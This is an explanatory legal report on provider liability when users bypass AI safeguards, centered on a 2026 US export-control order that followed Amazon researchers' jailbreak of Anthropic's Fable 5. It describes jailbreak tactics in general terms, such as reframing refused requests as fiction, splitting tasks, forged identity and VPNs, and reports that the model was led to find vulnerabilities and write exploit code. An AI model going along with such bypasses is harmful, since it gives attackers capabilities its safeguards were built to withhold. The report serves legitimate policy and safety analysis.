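# When does a bypassed AI safeguard count as the provider's violation? Strict liability, negligence and safe harbors

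## What does it mean to hold a provider responsible for a user's bypass?

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and gives users access to it, usually through a website, an app or a programming interface. Providers restrict who may use their models and what the models will do. Users bypass both kinds of restriction, some out of curiosity, some to reach a service unavailable in their country, and a few to do harm. A user who does this has broken the provider's rules. Whether the provider has broken the law is a separate question, and the answer depends on which body of law applies.

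The legal ideas involved are much older than AI, but the issue became pressing in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order apparently came because officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

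### Who may use a model, and what it will do

Access controls, such as location blocking, identity checks and vetted accounts, limit who can use a model. Suppose a provider does not serve a certain country, and a user in that country signs up through a virtual private network. The network routes the connection through a server in Canada, so the user appears to be in Canada. The user has bypassed an access control, even though the model is working normally.

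A use safeguard limits what a model will do for a user. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the bad ones. Suppose a model refuses a request from a user with a valid account. The user recasts the request as a scene in a novel, then as a question about history, and on the sixth try the model complies. This is a jailbreak, a bypass of a use safeguard by prompting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps can also work. Anthropic and others separate universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of blocked behavior, from narrow ones, which unlock a single behavior. "Safeguard bypass" covers any case in which a user gets past an access control or a use safeguard.

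*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of companies' safety policies, describes one policy that lists jailbreak robustness, usage monitoring and "trust-based access" as separate measures. Monitoring supports the other two, because it is how a provider finds out that someone got past them.

The distinction matters in law because some rules concern persons and places while others concern content. Bypassing an access control can be enough to cause a prohibited transaction. If sanctions forbid a company to supply services to a country, and no exemption or license applies, serving a hidden user there is a violation even if the user's request is harmless. With a jailbreak, the content matters. A provider may train its model to refuse things that no statute forbids, and a permitted user who obtains one of them has not put the provider in breach of anything.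 The jailbreak becomes a legal problem for the provider only where a rule, license or order covers the output or the safeguard itself.

### Whether there was a violation, and what it costs

Whether a provider committed a violation is a separate question from how large the penalty should be, though people who argue about provider liability often conflate the two. A legal regime can make it very easy to establish a violation and still set fairly light penalties.

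The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, enforces economic sanctions, which restrict dealings with listed people and companies and sometimes with whole countries. According to its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), OFAC may penalize a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was doing anything prohibited. A customer's convincing lie therefore does not undo the violation. But OFAC also weighs the company's awareness, its compliance program and what it did to put things right. It may then take no action, send a cautionary letter, issue a "Finding of Violation" (which is separate from a fine) or impose a civil penalty. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 for each apparent violation, so the total could be large for a service with thousands of hidden users.

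A provider's care still counts under a strict rule, but only later, when an official judges whether it should reduce the penalty. This protects the provider less reliably than a rule under which careful conduct means that no violation occurred, because the provider can insist on that outcome as a matter of law.

Export controls have a different regulator, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS administers and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The State Department regulates exports of weapons themselves, as Vinson & Elkins' *BIS Streamlines Voluntary Self-Disclosure Requirements* explains.

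Two unusual features of export law will matter for AI. Under the EAR, an export need not cross a border. A company in Boston that shows controlled source code to a visiting foreign engineer has made a "deemed export" to that engineer's country. BIS can also send a single company a private notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for specified transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes fairly regular use of such letters for semiconductor exports to China, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the June order to Anthropic as one.

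OFAC and BIS both encourage voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports a possible violation before the regulator learns of it. Disclosing to OFAC may halve the base penalty, the starting figure that a regulator adjusts up or down to set a civil penalty. Disclosure is also a mitigating factor under the export regulations, but BIS lets the enforcement office alone decide how much weight to give it, and a company that discloses can still face criminal prosecution.

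### Four ways to decide

Under strict liability, a company is liable for a prohibited result regardless of how much care it took or what it knew. It is enough to show that the result happened and that the company's conduct falls within the prohibition.

Under a negligence standard, the provider is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. Reasonable care has no fixed measure, so courts rely on proxies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. For jailbreaks, *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests asking whether the developer hired or assigned people to attack its own safeguards ("red-teaming"), and whether it used brittle safeguards when more robust ones were feasible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds the English *Bolam*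 case, under which a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice. That could help a provider whose defenses match accepted industry practice, even if a determined user can bypass them.

A knowledge standard makes the provider liable only where it knew, or had reason to know, of the prohibited use or user. In law, knowledge covers more than it does in everyday use. The definition in the EAR, as BIS quotes it, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. A commentary published by NYU Compliance & Enforcement describes the definition's target as willful blindness. Under BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, however, an exporter may generally rely on what the customer says and has a duty to inquire only if there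 are "red flags", meaning suspicious circumstances in the information that reaches the firm.

A due-diligence safe harbor protects a provider from liability, wholly or in part, if it followed procedures set in advance. It is more an exception than a standard, since there must be some underlying liability for it to lift. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to escape negligence liability, unless a legislature has said otherwise. With a full safe harbor, the legislature makes compliance sufficient. A provider can then know on launch day whether it is protected, but someone has to write the list of procedures before attackers have shown what it left out.

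### One forged passport

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a law forbids providers from giving a certain kind of technical help to anyone living in a named country. A provider blocks connections from that country, checks every new customer's passport, trains its model to refuse the forbidden requests and also runs classifiers. Before launch, it paid outside experts to spend two months attacking these defenses.

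A man in the barred country buys a forged Portuguese passport that passes the provider's checks, hides his location and opens an account. Over two weeks he rewords one request a few dozen times, and one version produces a usable answer. Nine days later the provider's monitoring flags the conversation. An employee reads it, closes the account and writes to the regulator.

Under strict liability the provider has committed a violation, because the law prohibited a result and that result occurred. The passport, the outside testing and the prompt letter to the regulator affect only the penalty, which might well be small or nothing.

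Under a negligence standard, the provider probably committed no violation, but a regulator could argue that a reasonable provider cuts off an account after the first dozen refused attempts, or runs monitoring that catches a forbidden answer in less than nine days. The dispute would be about what good providers do, and both sides would call experts.

A knowledge standard also clears the provider, at least for that one answer. Nobody at the company knew where the man lived, and his documents gave no hint of it. The refused attempts are harder to judge because they were in the provider's logs the whole time, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" what its computers have recorded but no employee has read. The red-flag guidance refers to information that comes to the firm, and it was written with order forms and shipping addresses in mind. After the ninth day this question no longer matters,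 because if the provider had left the account open, it would have supplied any later forbidden answer knowingly.

A safe harbor protects a provider that has taken every measure on a set list. If the list consists of passport checks, location blocking and testing before launch, a provider that did all three is protected, even if a more alert company would have caught the user in an afternoon. If the list also includes a video call with each new customer, and the provider skipped the calls because it thought them useless, it loses the protection even if it was right, and is judged by whatever standard would otherwise apply.

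The standards differ more in two variations of this case. In the first, the provider never checked identities, but nothing about this customer looked suspicious. In the second, the provider had every defense described above, but an employee saw the alert and did nothing while the man obtained further answers.

| Rule | The careful provider | No identity checks, no warning signs | Good defenses, ignored alert |
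|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Negligence standard | Probably none | Probably a violation | Violation |
| Knowledge standard | None | Probably none, unless it skipped the checks to avoid finding out | Violation, for answers after the alert |
| Due-diligence safe harbor | Protected if it completed the list | Unprotected if the list includes identity checks | Depends on whether the list covers alerts |

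The middle column covers the cases where negligence and knowledge standards can lead to different results. A careless provider can also lack knowledge, in which case it may not be liable under a pure knowledge standard.

The choice between strict liability and negligence matters mainly because providers cannot yet stop every bypass at a reasonable cost. If they could, any bypass would be proof of carelessness, and both standards would give the same verdict. Anthropic suspects that perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for anyone, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. Some users will therefore get past careful providers, and the legal standard determines whether those bypasses count as the provider's violations. That affects both what regulators hear about and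 robustness investment, which is what a provider spends to make bypasses rarer, harder or less harmful. The careful provider in the example has a violation to disclose under strict liability. Under negligence it may have none, and unless some other rule requires a report, it could close the account and say nothing.

### Penalties and damages

A victim who sues a provider for damages has to prove different things from a regulator seeking a penalty for a broken rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain the difference for AI developers. An injured person must show a causal chain from the developer's conduct to the harm, which is hard when someone whose password was stolen may never learn that an AI model was involved. Courts also tend to treat a third party's misuse as an intervening cause that frees the defendant from liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Providers may struggle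 to call jailbreaks unforeseeable when they publicly warn about them. Even so, US states could easily reach different answers, as they have on whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

In a damages suit, the provider can use the jailbreak as part of its defense. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) anticipates the argument that a user who got around the safeguards broke the causal link to the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer who makes this argument would have to prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its own safeguards were sufficient. The argument does not remove the violation when a regulator applies strict liability.

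The two kinds of liability can also arise separately. If the man with the forged passport reads his answer and never acts on it, nobody is injured and nobody can sue, but the provider may still owe a penalty. If a local teenager with a valid account jailbreaks the model and wrecks a neighbor's computer, the neighbor may have a claim even though no export or sanctions rule applies. A regulator's finding can sometimes support a victim's lawsuit, because courts often treat the violation of a protective statute as strong evidence of negligence. The rest of this report deals mainly with penalties, since regulators, not injured people, enforce export controls and sanctions.

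## What happened when the US government answered a jailbreak with export controls?

In the Fable 5 case, the government imposed a license requirement rather than a fine or a lawsuit. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to supply two of its models to foreigners. Within hours, the company withdrew both models from everyone. The license requirement lasted 18 days.

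### From release to shutdown

Officials were uneasy before anyone reported a jailbreak. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it said was too good at finding security holes in software to release generally. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could patch their own systems before attackers found the holes. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that access went first to 12 launch partners, then to some 40 software companies, and then to a list of 111 organizations that the administration approved. It also cites Washington Post reporting that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

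Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access at the government's request. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened export controls over Mythos reaching a foreign entity with Chinese ties, while a person close to Anthropic said the company had acted without any such threat. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. This history makes it hard to know how much of what followed resulted from the jailbreak.

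On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that catch cybersecurity and biology requests and pass them to a weaker model. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned at launch that someone probably would in time.

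Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call about something else, and that White House officials referred Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person who says instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern, not only Anthropic's.

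Senior officials met the next morning and asked for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at around noon. Three calls followed with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and far less dangerous than a broad jailbreak. The officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof." According to a source familiar with Anthropic, the company had 90 minutes to act. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

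Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Reports differ on whether he gave a reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, cites the risk of diversion and names China and Russia. The Bloomberg story in News Times says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports could be right if he named a type of risk but left out the facts behind it. Anthropic also complained that the letter lacked specifics.

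The order covered deemed exports, so giving a Canadian engineer in Seattle access counted as an export, as did giving access to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, which is much harder than blocking connections from a country. It therefore shut out every customer, even though the order did not tell it to stop serving Americans.

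The order was an odd fit for the problem. The weakness was in a safeguard on how the AI could be used, but Lutnick responded by restricting who could access it. Read literally, the order left any American free to try the same jailbreak. It became a general recall only because Anthropic could not determine its customers' nationalities. A provider with good nationality checks could have kept serving Americans without fixing the jailbreak. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

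### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made most of the government's public case. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos (Nolan, 2026) summarizes a post in which Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and its results ordinary.

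Anthropic later published the tests behind that reply, in which it gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could match Fable 5 on the single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution because it resembles more harmful activity. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* likewise describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as "not cutting-edge."

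These tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained but weaker evidence of what the technique could do, because a task that even Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to show how far the technique would go on a hard one. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, while its newest product was off the market. Its account changed slightly, too. On June 12 it described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it mentioned the exploit code, the part most likely to alarm an official, only in its June 30 post.

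An administration official cited by Nolan said other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the capability level that Mythos had reached. On this view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could also produce what the first bypass produced, because the next bypass of Fable 5 might unlock capabilities that GPT-5.5 lacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes this argument best: Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly, so if users can easily jailbreak Fable 5, the public version could present a foreseeable national security risk too.

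Much depends on what "easily" means. Amazon's researchers obtained one kind of behavior near the edge of what the classifiers block, but they did not remove the safeguards. Other testers had already spent thousands of hours without finding a broad bypass. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this bypass. Its tests do not show how worried officials should have been about later bypasses, and the government has published no technical assessment that would help answer that question.

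Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If it had, the case would involve an actual foreign user rather than just the risk of one. But the report relies on one anonymous source, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company.

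### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Officials complained about Anthropic's conduct at least as much as about the flaw. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A person familiar with the administration's thinking described Anthropic's opening position as "this is not a real issue." A senior official quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's handling of the concerns. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort.

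People close to Anthropic, however, say that the company never refused to resolve the issue, that nobody had warned it of a national security threat before that Friday, and that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, although it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

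The accounts are more compatible than they seem. Amodei apparently spent the calls arguing that the problem was small, which officials could reasonably have taken as a refusal. But the eventual fix was a newly trained classifier, which Anthropic could hardly have built and tested in 90 minutes, so the offer to "fix or withdraw" was in practice a demand to withdraw.

Officials used the word "recklessness", which implies fault, to justify an order that did not depend on fault. Their complaints would have needed much more support under a negligence standard. Knowing that a jailbreak could happen is weak evidence of negligence when every provider knows it, and Anthropic could have answered a charge of carelessness with its testing record and the government's approval. That approval gave the company no protection on June 12, but it might have protected it fully under a due-diligence safe harbor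 that listed government testing as one of its steps.

### How access came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. That day more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, partly because nobody had defined success. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan collected, officials insisted on guardrails that no one could bypass, which many experts consider impossible at present. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without perfect resistance, it might be enough if "everyone feels safe, secure and happy," a test that has little to do with safeguards.

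Personal relations seem to have mattered. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that friction eased partly because Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met with Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei took a hands-off role.

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5, the public model, stayed under restriction. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose its users, so in effect Commerce trusted access controls before it trusted the public model's use safeguards.

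The government lifted the remaining controls four days later. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes Lutnick as writing on June 30 that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported and does not measure resistance to new ones.

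The government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong." That assessment covers the safeguards in place on June 12, when another part of the department stopped the model's export, but it comes through Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after a June 2 executive order on AI.

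In return for the lifting, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company's own post is more specific:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, government partners will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
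- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and give the government computing capacity for testing.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks and began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

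Anthropic presents this as cooperation, and some of it extends work the company was already doing. But Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to meet its commitments. The promise to report misuse is therefore close to a legal duty, unlike voluntary self-disclosure, which leaves the choice to the company. It binds only Anthropic, which could lose its foreign market if it doesn't comply.

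### What Congress wanted to know

While the models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter, dated June 18, with 12 questions. The questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), cover most of what a provider would need to know to avoid the same treatment.

The members asked for the factual basis for finding a military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations behind that finding and the names of those who prepared them. They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether officials asked the company to act voluntarily, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem.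 Finally, the members wanted to know the criteria for lifting the requirement or granting a license, who would decide, and whether other developers had received or would receive such letters.

They asked for a reply by June 26, which was also the day of the partial clearance. It is unclear whether Commerce replied. Lutnick's letters to Anthropic, as reported in the press, explain little. On June 26 he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reporters at Axios and Bloomberg could not tell how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. The June 30 conditions describe what Anthropic must do from now on, but not how strong a safeguard has to be or how bad a bypass must be before the government steps in.

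### A lost market without a violation

The Commerce Department never accused Anthropic of breaking a rule. It threatened penalties for disobeying the order, but Anthropic obeyed and was not penalized. Even under strict liability, Anthropic might not have been punished, since the only confirmed users of the bypass were researchers at an American company who reported it. The order was more like a product recall than a penalty, because in a recall an official acts on a danger before anyone proves harm or fault.

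Governments have good reasons to want such a power. If a bypass opened up a model that could break into banks, a hearing about reasonable care would take too long. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, but objected that it got no such process.

A provider deciding what to spend on safeguards can hope that being careful will earn it a smaller fine. But the cost of a suspension depends on how much the provider sells and how long the talks take, and neither has much to do with how careful it was. That cost can be very large. When the order came, Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had just filed confidentially to go public. The lasting damage seems to have been modest, though Anthropic could not have known on June 12 that the talks would go so well.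 FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the order barely moved its central forecast. It also found that the order made very bad outcomes more likely, but that lifting it undid most of that effect.

The threat led to a better classifier against one technique in under three weeks. It less clearly gives providers a reason to build stronger safeguards before launch, because Anthropic had already invested heavily in them and still lost its market. A provider could just as easily conclude that it should win officials' goodwill early, or block far more than necessary.

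An AI company could also conclude that it should say less about its models. Amazon's researchers did what outside testers are supposed to do, and within days their finding had led to every customer losing access to the model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic's own candor also counted against it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said the company had written "the legal predicate" itself by describing its product as a munition.

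The episode also affected other companies. On June 26, OpenAI said it would first release a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Reports describe this as a response to a government request and mention no license requirement like Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

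At least one senior official still regards export controls as a way to manage AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told The Information in October that the controls can keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

According to Mayer Brown, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether export law applies to a jailbreak.

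## When would a bypass break export law?

No court has ruled on whether bypassing an AI safeguard can break export law, so the answer has to come from the EAR and a few letters that BIS wrote to cloud-computing companies between 2009 and 2014. Under these sources, a user who chats with a model while concealing that they are in a forbidden country usually causes no export violation. Jailbreaking the model may cause one, however, and the provider may be liable even if it had no way of knowing.

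A bypass breaks export law only if the provider exported something that needed a license. Liability for ordinary civil violations does not depend on what the provider knew, so an AI provider's best defense is usually that it exported nothing.

### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States "in any manner." Items include goods, software and technology, so emailing a blueprint to Paris is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts, as a "deemed export." It is treated as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

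According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, "foreign person" in this rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States or "protected individuals," a group that includes refugees. A provider that sorted its users by passport would therefore misclassify some of them, such as a French engineer with a green card.

The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which computers run and people can hardly read. A software company can therefore give its compiled program to a Chinese engineer in Boston without making a deemed export, though sending the same program to Shanghai would be an ordinary export.

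Whether a bypass breaks export law depends largely on the meaning of "release." Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology or source code when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A visitor standing near a secret machine does not cause a release if they learn nothing about how it works.

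The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* exempts from the EAR most unclassified technology and software that the public can get without restrictions on sharing it, for example from a library or an open website.

A bypass could involve an export of the model's weights, of the use of the model, or of a particular answer, and the rules for each are very different.

### The weights stay where they are

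A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But a user who reaches a model through a website never receives them. Using a forged passport or a clever prompt to bypass a safeguard normally leaves the weights on the provider's servers, so a bypass hardly ever causes this kind of export.

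Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would reach the provider's own foreign employees who work with them directly, including some of the people it would need to repair a faulty safeguard. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, argues that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. But weights also resemble object code, since a computer runs them and nobody can read them. If they count as object code, showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is not a deemed export.

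In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list as entry 4E091. The E marks the entry as technology rather than software, which has the letter D. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS has since deleted the entry.

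Export law still applies to the weights even though the entry was deleted. In training slides, BIS describes "catch-all" controls, which require a license for certain users or uses even when the item's classification would not. BIS could use such a control to stop a company from sending unlisted weights to a Chinese military laboratory.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exemption for published material, because it covers widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak for these two models. Members of the public could buy answers from Fable 5 but could not obtain or redistribute the software, and Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. The exemption fits an open-weight model much better, since its developer posts the weights for anyone to copy. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that guards its model stays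 within BIS's reach but may leave it by giving the model away.

### Using a model from abroad

Most bypasses of access controls involve someone using a model on a remote server. BIS considered a similar activity in 2009, when a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet. Customers supplied their own data and programs, and the company could not see what they were running. BIS replied that the service itself was not subject to the EAR because the company was not sending customers any goods, software or technology. The company therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

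That reply covered rented computers. Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with rented software, which is closer to what an AI provider sells. Foreign customers would send data to an application on an American server and get processed data back, without downloading the application. BIS found no export of software, even where the customer was a foreign government using certain encryption products.

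Lawyers disagreed about how much this settled. DeButts (2014) thought the 2014 letter completed the guidance for companies that sell software as an online service. An earlier assessment by the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) was less positive, noting that BIS had addressed a limited range of situations and had put the burden of compliance on the user. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a foreigner who runs a program on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on a hard drive at home. That is true and a fair complaint about the policy, but the EAR's definition depends on whether something moved or someone learned something, and a person can use a program for years without either happening.

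A person who uses Claude in Lyon sends a prompt and receives text, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. A Harvard Law Review essay therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release of the model's technology. The essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing.

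The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival rebuild much of the model, access eventually transfers some of the technology. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled engineer can recover source code from object code, with difficulty, but the EAR does not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

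The comparison works only for users inside the country, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users overseas, the cloud opinions are a better answer to the government. The distillation argument also proves little about ordinary use. A laboratory that sends millions of queries through fake accounts may well be extracting technology, but the June order also covered overseas users who are not, such as someone asking for help with a newsletter.

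Remote use is probably not an export under the existing rules, but the cloud opinions do not guarantee that. BIS issued them in response to particular companies' questions, and it warned in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations. An AI provider's facts differ because its own model writes the reply.

### When the answer is the export

Suppose a user in Shanghai jailbreaks a model and receives unpublished temperatures and timings for making a carbon fiber on the control list. The EAR, as quoted by Rozenshtein, defines technology as "information necessary" for the development or use of items that the regulations cover, and the definition also includes production know-how. The provider's server has therefore transmitted technology out of the country. If that technology needs a license for China, the cloud opinions do not protect the provider. In 2014 BIS added that there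 "may be export of technology" in such a service even though no software was exported.

The user's location and status determine whether an answer is an export, and of what kind. If the user is a Chinese student in Chicago, the written answer is a release and the provider has made a deemed export to China. The same answer given to an American in Chicago is not an export, however dangerous it may be. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to regulate jailbreaks through export law, because the harm from a forbidden answer does not depend much on the reader's citizenship.

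Most jailbreaks will not produce controlled technology. An answer that only repeats published facts is exempt, even if the provider's classifiers should have blocked it. The exemption will protect providers less as models get better at original work, because a model that devises a new manufacturing process gives the user unpublished information.

A provider might also deny that it was the exporter. In the 2009 opinion, BIS considered who exports the data that a customer generates on rented computers. It said that the customer is the principal party because it gets the main benefit, but that a customer abroad cannot be the "exporter," a term that covers only people in the United States. The cloud company was not the exporter either, unless it was acting as the customer's agent. If the customer was abroad and the company was not its agent, there was apparently no exporter.

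A provider seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that an AI answer containing controlled technology is likewise just data that the customer generated. The customers in 2009 brought their own programs, and the cloud company did not know what they computed, whereas an AI provider trained the model that supplied the carbon-fiber recipe, and its server sent the recipe out. Still, the 2009 opinion gives the provider some support, and a cautious lawyer would not call the point settled.

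### Did the June order have a legal basis?

In his June letter, Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence and a statute about emerging technology. Neither fits well.

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* restricts exports for the use of military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries. BIS may tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach one of those agencies or serve their purposes. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so a company that receives this notice is unlikely to get a license.

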